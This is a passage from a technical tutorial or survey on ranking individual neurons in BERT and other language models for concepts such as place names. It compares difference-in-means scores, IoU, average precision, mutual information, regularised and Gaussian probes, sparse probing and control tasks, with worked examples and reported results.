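This is partly caused by layer normalisation, the last step of each layer. It rescales a token's vector, then multiplies dimension i by a learned number γᵢ and adds a second, βᵢ. *Positional Artefacts* reports that for dimension 557, γ is among the six largest values in the first normalisation step of each of the first ten layers. Since βᵢ is the same for every token, it cancels when we subtract one average from another, but γᵢ still multiplies the result. A dimension with ten times the usual γ therefore has ten times the difference between places and other words, and ten times the random variation.

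Suppose an ordinary neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 and an outlier's have one of 5. With 200 places and 200 other tokens, the standard error of the difference in means is a tenth of the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the outlier. The outlier can therefore easily show a difference of 0.5 by chance. For an ordinary neuron to show the same difference, its mean activation on places would have to be a whole standard deviation above its mean on other tokens.

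Antverg and Belinkov found that in XLM-R, the Probeless rankings for every pair of attributes and languages overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, and usually more. They suggest that some neurons encode several attributes. That may be right, but a few dimensions with large values would produce some of the same overlap if they ranked near the top of every list. An easy check is to rank the neurons for places, for past-tense verbs, and for tokens split into two groups at random. If the same few neurons top all three lists, their scale is probably the cause.

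### Dividing by the spread or by the range

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) deals with outliers by standardising, which means subtracting each dimension's mean over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. It does this to stop a few dimensions from dominating a measure of similarity between whole vectors, but the same step works for ranking neurons. Subtracting the mean makes no difference to a difference in averages, so only the division matters:

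(μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)) / σ

In the example, σ is the neuron's standard deviation over all nine tokens. C drops from first place to last and A comes first.

If p is the share of tokens that belong to the concept, multiplying the score by √(p(1 − p)) gives the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation and a label that is 1 for places and 0 for everything else. In the example, the correlations are 0.84 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.40 for C. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the score can't exceed 2 in a balanced set (p = 0.5), however far apart the two groups are.

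A few extreme tokens can inflate the standard deviation σ. *Positional Artefacts* reports that the first position in BERT has an unusual position vector, and the special start token always occupies that position. It therefore makes sense to leave special tokens out when computing σ.

MeanSelect, which Fan and colleagues propose in an appendix, divides the difference by the neuron's range on the concept instead:

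R(n, C) = (μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)) / (n_max − n_min)

Here n_max and n_min are the neuron's highest and lowest activations on the concept's tokens. A neuron for places should activate strongly on every place token, whatever the sentence. The subtraction removes neurons that activate strongly on all tokens.

Only two tokens determine the denominator, so changing one can change the ranking. If A's weak place had an activation of 1.9 instead of 0.4, A's MeanSelect score would rise from 0.84 to 9.25, above B's. In real data, the weak token could be a labelling mistake, such as a person named Georgia tagged as a place. The range also grows with the number of tokens. For normally distributed activations, it is about 5.5 standard deviations with 200 tokens and 6.5 with 1,000, so scores for concepts with different numbers of tokens aren't comparable.

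B ranks first under MeanSelect because its activations on place tokens lie within 0.2 of each other. The formula ignores how much activations vary across the contrast tokens, and B's activations on half of those tokens are as high as on the places. Replacing the range with the gap between, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles would reduce the influence of single tokens, but the formula would still ignore variation among the contrast tokens. I think the absolute difference divided by the standard deviation is the better default.

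### Counting the tokens above a threshold

Intersection over union (IoU) ignores the exact size of an activation. The researcher chooses a threshold δ for the neuron, counts every token above it as active, and compares the active tokens with the concept:

IoU(n, C) = (active tokens that are places) / (tokens that are active, places, or both)

A score of 1 means that the active tokens are exactly the places. In the example, three tokens pass the threshold for each neuron. B's top three are two persons and one place, so one token is both active and a place, and five are at least one of the two, which gives a score of 1/5 = 0.2. Three tokens chosen at random would include one place on average, so B's score is no better than chance.

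Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used IoU to describe neurons in an image classifier and in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Fan and colleagues adapted it to tokens, but the activation threshold doesn't carry over easily. For images, Mu and Andreas set the threshold so that each neuron was active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels. If a neuron is active on one share of the tokens and the concept covers another, the highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger. If half the tokens were places, a neuron active on 0.5 per cent of the tokens, all of them places, would score only 0.01. For sentences, Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero, because their neurons output zero when inactive. In BERT's layer outputs, zero doesn't mark a neuron as inactive.

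Using one fixed threshold for all neurons is also risky. Fan and colleagues warn that IoU may select neurons that exceed the threshold whatever the word is, and outlier dimensions are obvious candidates. In a balanced set, a neuron that is active on every token scores 0.5, although its activity doesn't help distinguish places from other tokens. A more informative neuron that is active on 60 per cent of the places and 25 per cent of the other tokens scores only 0.48. Setting a separate threshold for each neuron, so that as many tokens exceed it as there are places, avoids both problems.

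Mu and Andreas also look for combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. They start with single concepts, keep the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extend each by another concept, and repeat. The best single label for one image neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-part formula covering courts, pitches and baseball fields but excluding football fields raised this to 0.17, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general. With the threshold at B's top six tokens, "place" scores 0.5 and "place OR person" scores 1.0, so the same approach would identify B.

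This search may miss the best formula, since it discards most candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that considering them all would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in the setting of Mu and Andreas, far too many to run. Another variant, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), counts a token as active if the neuron's activation on it lies between two thresholds. That would suit BERT better, because a neuron could then count as a place neuron even if its activations on places are low or middling.

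In the sentence model, one neuron was active mainly when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. It had an IoU of 0.12 with a five-part formula. Because the inputs were pairs of sentences, this result doesn't show a response to any particular token, though the neuron looks a little like a person neuron. Also, the better a simple formula matched a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). Mu and Andreas think such neurons reflect shortcuts, like treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. So a high IoU doesn't mean that a neuron helps the model reason well.

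### Average precision

Average precision scores a neuron without needing an activation threshold. The tokens are sorted from highest activation to lowest. For each token labelled as a place, the share of places is calculated among all tokens up to and including it. Average precision is the mean of these shares.

Sorted by B's activation, the tokens begin person, place, person, place, place. The shares of places among the tokens up to and including each place are 1/2, 2/4 and 3/5, which average 0.53. A scores 1.0 and C scores 0.70, so the three neurons rank in the same order as under IoU. In a large dataset, a neuron unrelated to places scores about p, the share of tokens that are places. A score of 0.5 is therefore poor in a balanced set, where p is 0.5, but excellent in ordinary text, where p is much lower.

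Average precision depends only on the order of the tokens, so multiplying a neuron's activations by ten has no effect, and outlier dimensions gain no advantage. The size of the gap between places and persons doesn't matter either, so A scores 1 even though its weakest place is at 0.4 and its strongest person at 0.2. If that place fell to 0.15, A's average precision would drop to 0.92 and its IoU to 0.5, so average precision is less sensitive to tokens close to the cut. Neurons whose activations fall on places score below p and can only be found by reversing the sign of the activations and computing the score again.

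Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, scored units in BERT, RoBERTa and several other models in this way, using whole sentences. A unit's value for a sentence was its highest activation on any token. They represented each of 1,641 concepts with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain a word in a particular dictionary sense, and compared these with up to 1,000 sentences that don't.

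Taking a neuron's maximum activation over a sentence would work badly for places and persons, because a news sentence often contains both. A person neuron would have a high maximum on many of the sentences labelled as containing a place. When every token has a label, this step is unnecessary and the same formula applies directly to tokens.

Unlike most of the work described so far, Suau and colleagues examined the outputs of the linear steps inside each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. BERT-base has 9 × 768 = 6,912 of these units per layer, including the 3,072 feed-forward neurons before the activation function is applied. In GPT2-L, a text-generating model, the feed-forward step that expands the vector had good detectors for more than ten times as many concepts as the step that shrinks it again, though it has only four times as many units. RoBERTa-L, the large version of RoBERTa,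 showed a similar pattern. The shrinking step feeds most directly into a layer's output, so good single-neuron detectors may be rarer among the output dimensions than among feed-forward neurons, but Suau and colleagues did not test the output dimensions.

In RoBERTa-L, nearly every ordinary word sense had at least one unit with an average precision above 0.90. The median concept had seven units above 0.95, out of 221,184. But the contrast sentences did not contain the word, so a unit that responds to its spelling would score just as well. Suau and colleagues therefore made 297 harder concepts, in which both sets of sentences use the word, but in different senses. The best units for these concepts ranged from good to poor, and many of the concepts had no good unit.

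This harder test is like comparing "Washington" the city with "Washington" the president. BERT-base passed it for 17 of the 297 concepts, with a required average precision of 0.985, and RoBERTa-base passed it for 11. These concepts were mostly common words such as "chair" and "lead", so the results for names could differ. Suau and colleagues suggest that distinguishing meanings may take a set of units rather than one.

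### How much a neuron tells us about the label

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. It can pick up relationships that a difference in means would miss, for example a neuron that takes middling values on places and either high or low values on everything else. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, base two scores on it. They define the saliency of neuron i for concept j as their mutual information, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its selectivity as

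selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / (sum of neuron i's saliencies for all concepts in the set)

A neuron with a high saliency for places and for nothing else has a selectivity close to 1. (The selectivity of a probe is a different measure, which compares a classifier's accuracy on real and random labels.)

For a rough calculation by hand, we can reduce B's activations to high or low, with the cut at 1. B is then high on all six names and low on all three lower-case words. Its saliency is 0.27 for places, 0.27 for persons and 1.0 for names in general. If our concepts are only place and person, B's selectivity for places is 0.5. Adding "name" to the set reduces it to 0.18. If "place" is the only concept, the selectivity is 1, as it would be for any neuron with some saliency for places. So selectivity can show that B isn't specific to places, but only if the set of concepts includes the right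 alternative.

Knauer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the concept set. Mutual information also has no sign, so a neuron can be "salient" for persons without ever being high on one. With a cut at 0.3, neuron A has a saliency of 1.0 for places and 0.27 for persons, the latter only because a token on which A is high can't be a person. The neuron's average activation on each group shows which categories it is high on.

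The more transferable part of ConceptTracer is its permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the scores, and checks how often the best score from shuffled labels matches or exceeds the real one. Using the best score across all neurons and concepts corrects for the number of neuron-concept pairs tested. With labelled tokens, the test should shuffle labels between words instead of between tokens, because occurrences of the same word aren't independent examples.

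Knauer and colleagues tried ConceptTracer on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. They used hospital records, with diagnoses as the concepts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. The researchers haven't shown that ConceptTracer works on a language model, though nothing in its formulas prevents its use on BERT.

### The calibrated concept profile

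The scores so far use the labelled text as it is. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) also controls the text, and measures how much the result would change with a different sample. Wilam tested the method on Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, in the code-writing model OpenCoder-1.5B, not on BERT. The test scored all 147,456 feed-forward neurons in OpenCoder's 24 layers.

A computer program generates three sets of short pieces of code:

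- The target set contains the construct in its normal role, such as `for` starting a loop.
- The decoy set contains the same word in another role, for example `for` inside a comment or as part of a name.
- The baseline set is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

Everything else, such as variable names, length and nearby constructs, varies at the rates found in a large collection of public Python files. For places, the target set might contain sentences about Washington the city, while the decoy set contains sentences about Washington the president.

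The profile gives each neuron one number. Wilam first converts each activation x into units of the neuron's ordinary spread,

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation in the baseline set. The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z on the target set minus its average z on the decoy set. A value of 2 means that the construct's role raises the neuron by two ordinary standard deviations more than the word alone does.

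This is close to dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation, except that Wilam computes μ₀ and σ₀ separately for twenty kinds of position, defined by the type of token and which fifth of the text it is in. Using fewer kinds changed which neurons ranked highest, and the new lists had median overlaps of 0.73 to 0.87 with the originals. In BERT, it would make sense to separate capitalised words that open a sentence from those in the middle of one.

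To measure noise, Wilam generates the target and decoy sets twice and compares the two profiles. If cos is the cosine between them (1 when they point in the same direction), the distance is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

and this distance serves as the unit for other comparisons. The two draws share the same eight basic code patterns for each construct and differ only in their surroundings, so d leaves out part of the uncertainty. For place names, it would be better to use different towns in the two draws.

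Wilam also runs nine checks. Only the two that test for spurious profiles have a pass mark, and the other seven show which comparisons are safe. The last column gives my suggestion for a similar question about places.

| Check | Outcome in OpenCoder | Similar question for places |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between draws | Median cosine of 0.986 | Do two samples of sentences give the same neurons? |
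| Number of texts | 56 of 720 were enough for a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile (median) | How many sentences do we need? |
| Text length | Median of 2.4% of neurons affected, but 49% for `for` loops and 55% for `with` statements | Do long and short sentences agree? |
| Different mix of surroundings | Profile moved by a median of 2.34 d | Do news and fiction agree? |
| Stated uncertainty | Too small for 33 of 188 constructs | Do repeated samples vary more than we claim? |
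| Matching of nearby constructs | Outside the planned limit for all 8 constructs tested | Does "in" come before places more often than before decoys? |
| Shuffled labels | Real profile 10.7 times the 95th percentile of shuffled ones (median); passed | Would random labels give an equally strong result? |
| Two halves of one set | Real profile 12.8 times the 95th percentile (median); passed | Do two random groups of places differ as much as places and persons? |
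| Minimum allowed spread | Almost no effect | Do nearly constant neurons get huge scores? |

The result most relevant to a search in BERT is that varying the mix of surroundings changed the profile more than twice as much as drawing a new sample did. A ranking based on news text may therefore stay nearly the same across samples of news but differ from one based on novels.

To test whether the neurons matter, Wilam set the top 5 per cent for each construct (7,373 neurons) to zero. This raised the loss more than zeroing a random set of the same size. At the end of the main training run, the median extra rise was 0.40 nats, which corresponds to a drop of about a third in the probability the model gives the correct next token. The effect was above the average for random sets in 14 of the 16 constructs tested.

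This is good evidence for the sets as a whole, but each set has thousands of neurons and the test doesn't show what any one of them does. For eight of the 16 constructs, removing the chosen neurons did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. For the other eight, at least one random set did as much. Neurons chosen with a single μ₀ and σ₀ for all positions did more damage than those chosen with twenty pairs, with a median extra rise of 0.73 nats. Wilam explains that the simpler version includes neurons whose activations are large because of the word's position, and removing large values tends to do more harm. So the amount of damage isn't a reliable way to choose between scores.

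Wilam also trained linear probes to tell the target and decoy sets apart. In the trained model, their median accuracy was 0.999, and at least 145 of 164 constructs reached 0.99. Because most constructs scored near the maximum, accuracy can't show which are more strongly represented or how they change during training, but the profile can. For instance, the top neurons for `for` in a loop and `for` in a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list) overlapped by only about 0.26, while a probe separated the two uses almost perfectly.

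A linear probe has a weight for every neuron, and those weights can be ranked too. Wilam says that a probe doesn't show which neurons carry a property, which is true of the probe's accuracy. Multiplying the profile by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which adjusts for neurons that rise and fall together, gives the weights of one type of linear probe. Scores that treat neurons one at a time don't make this adjustment, so ten near-copies of the same neuron can fill the first ten places in a ranking.

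## Ranking neurons with a trained classifier

Because a linear probe learns all its weights jointly, it can find neurons that are informative only in combination. The table gives invented activations for two neurons on two place tokens and two person tokens. Some of the tokens are in upper case, as in a headline.

| Token | Neuron D | Neuron E | D − E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PARIS | 2 | 1 | 1 |
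| Obama | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OBAMA | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron D rises by 1 for a place and by another 1 for upper case, so it has the same value on "Paris" and "OBAMA". Neuron E rises only for upper case. Its mean is 0.5 on both places and persons, so ranking neurons by difference in means would put it at the bottom. But subtracting E from D removes the effect of upper case and separates places from persons perfectly. A linear probe can find this combination, and would give E a large negative weight.

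The example also shows why weights are easy to misread. Neuron E now ranks near the top for places, although it only tracks capital letters. A large weight means that a neuron helps the probe identify places, but the neuron may not respond to places.

### Linguistic Correlation Analysis, step by step

The probe in Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) is a logistic regression. For places against other tokens, it adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability:

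s = b + Σ θ(n) z(n, w)

P(place) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

θ(n) is the weight of neuron n, and b is a constant. If there are several tags, such as PER, GEO and ORG, each tag has its own set of weights.

Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log P(correct label of w) + λ₁ Σ |θ(n)| + λ₂ Σ θ(n)²

The first term measures errors. A token adds 0.11 to it if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The other two terms, called L1 and L2, are penalties on large weights, and the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set their strengths. Using both penalties together is called elastic-net regularization.

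Dalvi and colleagues chose the coefficients by trying a grid of values on English part-of-speech tags. The probe's accuracy was 94.0 per cent without penalties and 93.4 per cent with both coefficients at 0.00001, the setting they used throughout. Increasing the L1 coefficient reduced accuracy much faster than increasing the L2 coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy was 80.5 per cent with L2 alone and 14.3 per cent with L1 alone.

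Durrani and colleagues found this manual choice cumbersome and error-prone, and automated it with a score for each pair of coefficients:

S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_free − A_pen)

A_top is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20 per cent of neurons and sets the rest to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the bottom 20 per cent. A_free is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_pen is the accuracy with them. The score is therefore higher for penalties that widen the accuracy gap between top and bottom neurons while reducing the probe's overall accuracy only slightly. A wide gap is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems, because the search selected the penalties for producing that gap.

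To rank neurons for places, the researcher sorts them by the absolute value of their weights for the place label. Dalvi and colleagues select neurons from the top of this ranking until the group holds a chosen share of the total absolute weight, and call those neurons salient. If four neurons have absolute weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first holds 40 per cent of the total and the first two hold 70 per cent.

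To rank neurons for a whole tagset, the algorithm starts with a small share, collects the salient neurons for every tag, then gradually raises the share and appends any new neurons. A neuron may rank high in this combined list because it is salient for verbs, so a search for place neurons should use only the weights for the place label.

Finally, Durrani and colleagues cut the list to a minimal set. They train a probe on all the neurons, then retrain it on the top few, adding 1 per cent of the total at a time until its accuracy is within half a percentage point of the full probe's. For BERT's semantic tags as a whole, this took about 400 of 9,984 neurons. The set is minimal only among sets taken from the top of this ranking. If two of the top neurons are near copies, a smaller set that leaves one out could work equally well.

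The size of a weight also depends on the neuron's scale. If one neuron's activations are ten times as large as another's, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the sum. An outlier dimension can therefore influence the probe strongly and still rank low, unlike in a ranking by raw difference in means, where its large scale pushes it up. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training removes the problem.

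### When two neurons are near copies

Suppose neuron P tracks places, and neuron Q always takes 0.9 times P's value. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the probe's predictions require a total weight of 4 on this signal:

θ(P) + 0.9 θ(Q) = 4

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation and give exactly the same predictions. The penalties determine which pair the training arrives at.

| Penalty | Weight of P | Weight of Q |
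|---|---|---|
| L1 alone | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| L2 alone | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Both, with equal coefficients | 2.23 | 1.96 |

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. It is 4 if all the weight is on P and 4.44 if it is all on Q, so the classifier puts all the weight on P. Q falls to the bottom of the ranking, even though it separates places exactly as well as P. In real data, a tiny difference between the two neurons or a different sample of text could reverse their positions.

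L2 penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2.21² + 1.99² = 8.8 for the two neurons together and 16 for P alone. Both neurons therefore stay in the list, but each has about half the weight that P had under L1. A third neuron with an independent signal and a weight of 3 would rank second under L1 and first under L2. If the layer contained ten identical copies, each would get a weight of only 0.4, and the best signal for places could fall to the middle of the ranking.

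Fan and colleagues include each penalty alone as a ranking method. They attribute the L1 version to Radford and colleagues, who wanted a few specialised neurons, and the L2 version to Lakretz and colleagues. Elastic net combines the two penalties, and in this example it behaves almost exactly like L2.

The problem may be worse when a single probe covers all the layers, as in Durrani and colleagues' work on BERT. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so neuron 300 in layer 6 presumably resembles neuron 300 in layer 5. If a place signal persists through six layers, the probe could split the weight for that signal among six corresponding neurons. Training one probe per layer avoids this but makes the layers harder to compare.

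### One Gaussian for each class

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) argue against ranking neurons by their classifier weights, because the weights are sensitive to correlations between neurons, differences in scale and the choice of regularization penalty. They instead rank sets of neurons by how well a probe predicts the labels from each set alone.

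Choosing neurons one at a time requires training many probes. Finding the best single neuron in a layer takes 768 probes, finding its best partner takes 767 more, and choosing 50 neurons this way takes 37,175 in total. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining with a probe that they fit once and can then apply to any subset of neurons.

For each class v, such as place or person, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, which describes a cloud of vectors by its centre μ_v and its covariance matrix Σ_v. The matrix records how widely each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class for a vector z:

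P(v | z) = p(v) N(z; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(z; μ_u, Σ_u)

where p(v) is the share of tokens in class v, N is the height of the Gaussian at z, and the sum runs over all the classes u. To get the probe for neurons 4 and 17 only, one keeps those two entries of each μ and the matching two rows and columns of each Σ. Nothing needs retraining, because the remaining numbers already describe the smaller cloud.

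The search is greedy. It first picks the neuron whose one-neuron probe gives the highest probability to the correct labels on held-out data, then the neuron that improves this probe most, and so on. A near copy of a chosen neuron adds almost nothing, so it ends up far down the list, as under L1. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten doesn't affect the choice. Because the probe models each class with its own spread, it can use a neuron that takes middling values on places and extreme values on everything else, which a linear probe can't.

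For 768 neurons, the covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries per class, far more than a few hundred tokens can determine. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a prior that pulls the matrix towards one with no correlations. They also left out any label with fewer than 100 word types in any part of their data, which would exclude the "-shire" counties in BCN. They tested grammatical attributes in the last layer of multilingual BERT across 36 languages, and about 35 neurons per attribute were enough on average. In English, two neurons largely separated past from present tense.

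### Where the Gaussian and the greedy search fail

A neuron might have activations close to 4 on cities and close to 0 on rivers. If half the places are rivers and the other half cities, the Gaussian fitted to places is centred on 2, a value the neuron takes on no place. The probe would then give its highest density for "place" to tokens that aren't places. A single Gaussian fits the contrast set even worse, because "everything that isn't a place" combines verbs, commas and surnames. Separate Gaussians for persons and for ordinary words should help somewhat.

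Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that real activations are unlikely to be Gaussian, and they saw the effect in their results. Once they had added a certain number of neurons, their estimate of how much information the probe captured about the label began to fall. An extra neuron can't remove information, so the fall must come from the probe. They therefore reported the best value that any smaller subset had reached.

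The greedy search can also miss neurons that are informative only in combination. Suppose two neurons are both high or both low on places, while on persons one is high and the other low. Together they identify the category perfectly, and a Gaussian probe for the pair would detect this because their correlation is positive for places and negative for persons. But each neuron is high equally often in both classes, so neither improves the probe by itself, and the search may never reach the pair. The search also never removes a neuron that later choices have made redundant.

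### A probe trained on random subsets

A linear probe avoids the Gaussian's problem with the shape of the data, but it works badly on subsets of neurons because training fits its weights to all 768 neurons together. If we keep D and set E to zero, D's weight is wrong because it was fitted jointly with E's.

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, solve this by hiding a random selection of neurons at each training step. The probe ends up with one set of weights that works reasonably well whichever neurons are available, and a greedy search can then use it without retraining. They tried two ways of drawing the subset:

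- Poisson sampling flips a separate coin for each neuron, with a probability that the training adjusts.
- Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the subset, from anywhere in the range, and then draws a subset of that size. Small subsets therefore come up much more often than with independent coins.

The training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the correct labels, averaged over the subsets, plus a term that rewards variety among the subsets. Without that term, the training could concentrate on only a few subsets.

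Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute in multilingual BERT. They measured normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the label that a probe removes. A perfect probe scores 1, one that uses only the label frequencies scores 0, and one that is confidently wrong can score far below 0. The table gives averages over 100 randomly drawn subsets of each size.

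| Neurons in the subset | Conditional Poisson | Poisson | Linear, trained on all neurons | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −3.97 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 | −61.70 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1,067.08 |

With 50 neurons, the conditional Poisson probe beat the linear probe in nearly every comparison and the Gaussian probe in 58 per cent of them, but it did slightly worse when all 768 neurons were used. Sharing one set of weights across subsets also gave lower scores than retraining. On six attributes, a probe retrained for each subset of 50 neurons scored 0.36, compared with 0.21 for conditional Poisson. Retraining took hours, while the Poisson probe took minutes or less.

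The Gaussian's large negative scores make it look worse than it is. It tended to get more labels right than the new probes, but it was very overconfident when it was wrong, and this measure penalizes overconfidence. For subsets of up to about ten neurons, it was roughly as good as conditional Poisson. The linear probe in the table isn't quite LCA, because Stańczak and colleagues evaluated subsets instead of ranking neurons by weight. Their results show that the new probe gives better estimates of what a subset contains, but it is not yet known whether it would find better place neurons than LCA.

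### Limiting the classifier to a few neurons

Another approach is to limit the probe to k neurons from the start. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls this sparse probing. With k = 1, it finds the best single neuron for a category, and raising k shows how much adding neurons improves classification.

Testing every set of k neurons would take far too long, so Gurnee and colleagues use two shortcuts. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on these, and repeats until one neuron is left. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set, but it is practical only for small k. To save time, both methods first discard neurons with a small difference in means. The proof therefore covers only the remaining neurons, which would not include neuron E from the start of the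 section.

The probes are scored by precision (the share of tokens the probe classifies as places that are places) and recall (the share of places that the probe finds). Together, these scores suggest how a neuron's category differs from the label. A neuron for cities would have high precision but low recall for "place", because it misses rivers. A neuron for all names would have high recall but low precision. A polysemantic neuron can also have high recall and low precision, so it's worth reading the false positives to tell the two apart.

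Gurnee and colleagues applied this to seven sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia models generate text from left to right. For several tests on facts about persons, they took names from Wikidata with each person's occupation, gender, sport or political party. They used no name more than three times per dataset and probed the activations only on the surname, since a first name can reveal gender.

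They found single neurons that picked out the names of athletes in one sport, and others that indicated a person's gender or whether the person was alive. But when they averaged each athlete neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most responded to the sport in general, including its athletes' names. The ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. A search that compares hockey players only with other athletes can't distinguish a neuron for hockey players from one for hockey or Canada.

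Other categories did need a combination of neurons. For the phrase "social security", three neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase and to many unrelated ones, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else observed. A neuron can also score well without being specific to its category. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with a combined precision and recall score (F1) above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were section titles, which were too rare in the random contrast set to affect the score much.

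Gurnee and colleagues probed feed-forward neurons in text-generating models. They deliberately did not probe layer outputs, because nothing in the architecture particularly favors aligning a category with a single output dimension. Sparse probing runs unchanged on BERT's 768 output dimensions, but places and persons may well require a larger k there.

Like L1, a sparse probe leaves out neurons that duplicate the ones it has already chosen. A researcher can find these duplicates by deleting the chosen neurons and repeating the search until the accuracy drops.

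### Reading a category or memorising names

A linear probe has enough parameters to memorise many names. With 768 inputs and a constant, it can reproduce any labelling of 769 vectors unless the vectors are affinely dependent, which is unusual. If every name had a single vector, such a probe could memorise random labels for several hundred names. In BERT, a name's vector varies with context, which makes memorising harder but doesn't prevent it.

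Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can memorise the labels of individual words. They give each word type a random label and use it for every occurrence of the word. For example, "Paris" might always be labelled a person and "Obama" a place. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels have no pattern, the probe can succeed only by memorising the label of each word. The selectivity of the probe is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

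They tested this on part-of-speech tags with ELMo, a recurrent model released shortly before BERT. The second probe in the table has an extra layer of 1,000 units between its inputs and its output.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes perform almost equally well on real tags, but the larger one could have reached that accuracy almost entirely by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer examples and using a suitable L2 penalty also helped. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not help consistently.

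Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The same could happen in BERT's lower layers, where a place probe might do well just by recognising names.

A probe that uses fewer neurons can memorise less. On semantic tags, Durrani and colleagues' probe of BERT had a selectivity of 5.8 with all 9,984 neurons and 27.2 with the top 400. Its accuracy on the real tags hardly changed, so its accuracy on random tags must have fallen from about 86 to about 65 per cent.

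A control task can detect memorisation only if each word keeps the same random label throughout and some words appear in both the training and the test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes a control task simply as random labels assigned to inputs. If a researcher drew a new label for every token, "Paris" could be a place in one sentence and a person in the next, and nothing a probe memorised would help it on the test data. Accuracy on the control would drop to chance, and selectivity would look excellent however much the real probe had memorised. The same happens if the training and test data share no words, but then accuracy on the real labels already shows whether the probe works on new names, so a control task adds little.

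Random labels can also control for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that could exploit a vector's position in a sequence, and one of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. For places, one could shuffle the labels among tokens with the same capitalisation and the same position in the sentence. The control probe could still use these two properties, so selectivity would measure how much accuracy the real probe adds beyond them. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler version when predicting which countries share a border. It shuffles the answers ten times and subtracts the average accuracy on the shuffled answers from the accuracy on the real ones.

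*Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts some doubt on the measure. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. A probe can recall a word's random label only if it can identify the word from its vector, so the score depends on the model's vectors as well as the probe, although success on random labels is usually attributed to the probe alone.

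Selectivity describes the probe as a whole, so a highly selective probe can still give a large weight to a neuron that responds to capital letters.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 weights | One classifier per penalty setting | A few neurons carry the category | A short list without near copies |
| L2 weights | One classifier per penalty setting | Correlated neurons carry it jointly | Finding whole groups of neurons |
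| LCA | One classifier per pair of settings | Weights reflect importance once scales are equal | A general ranking of a layer |
| Gaussian with greedy search | One fit, then thousands of quick evaluations | Each class forms one bell-shaped cloud | Sets of up to about ten neurons |
| Conditional Poisson probe | Slower to train than the Poisson version | One set of weights can serve every subset | Comparing sets of 50 neurons or more |
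| Adaptive thresholding | A series of shrinking classifiers | Useful neurons differ in their means | Seeing how accuracy depends on k |
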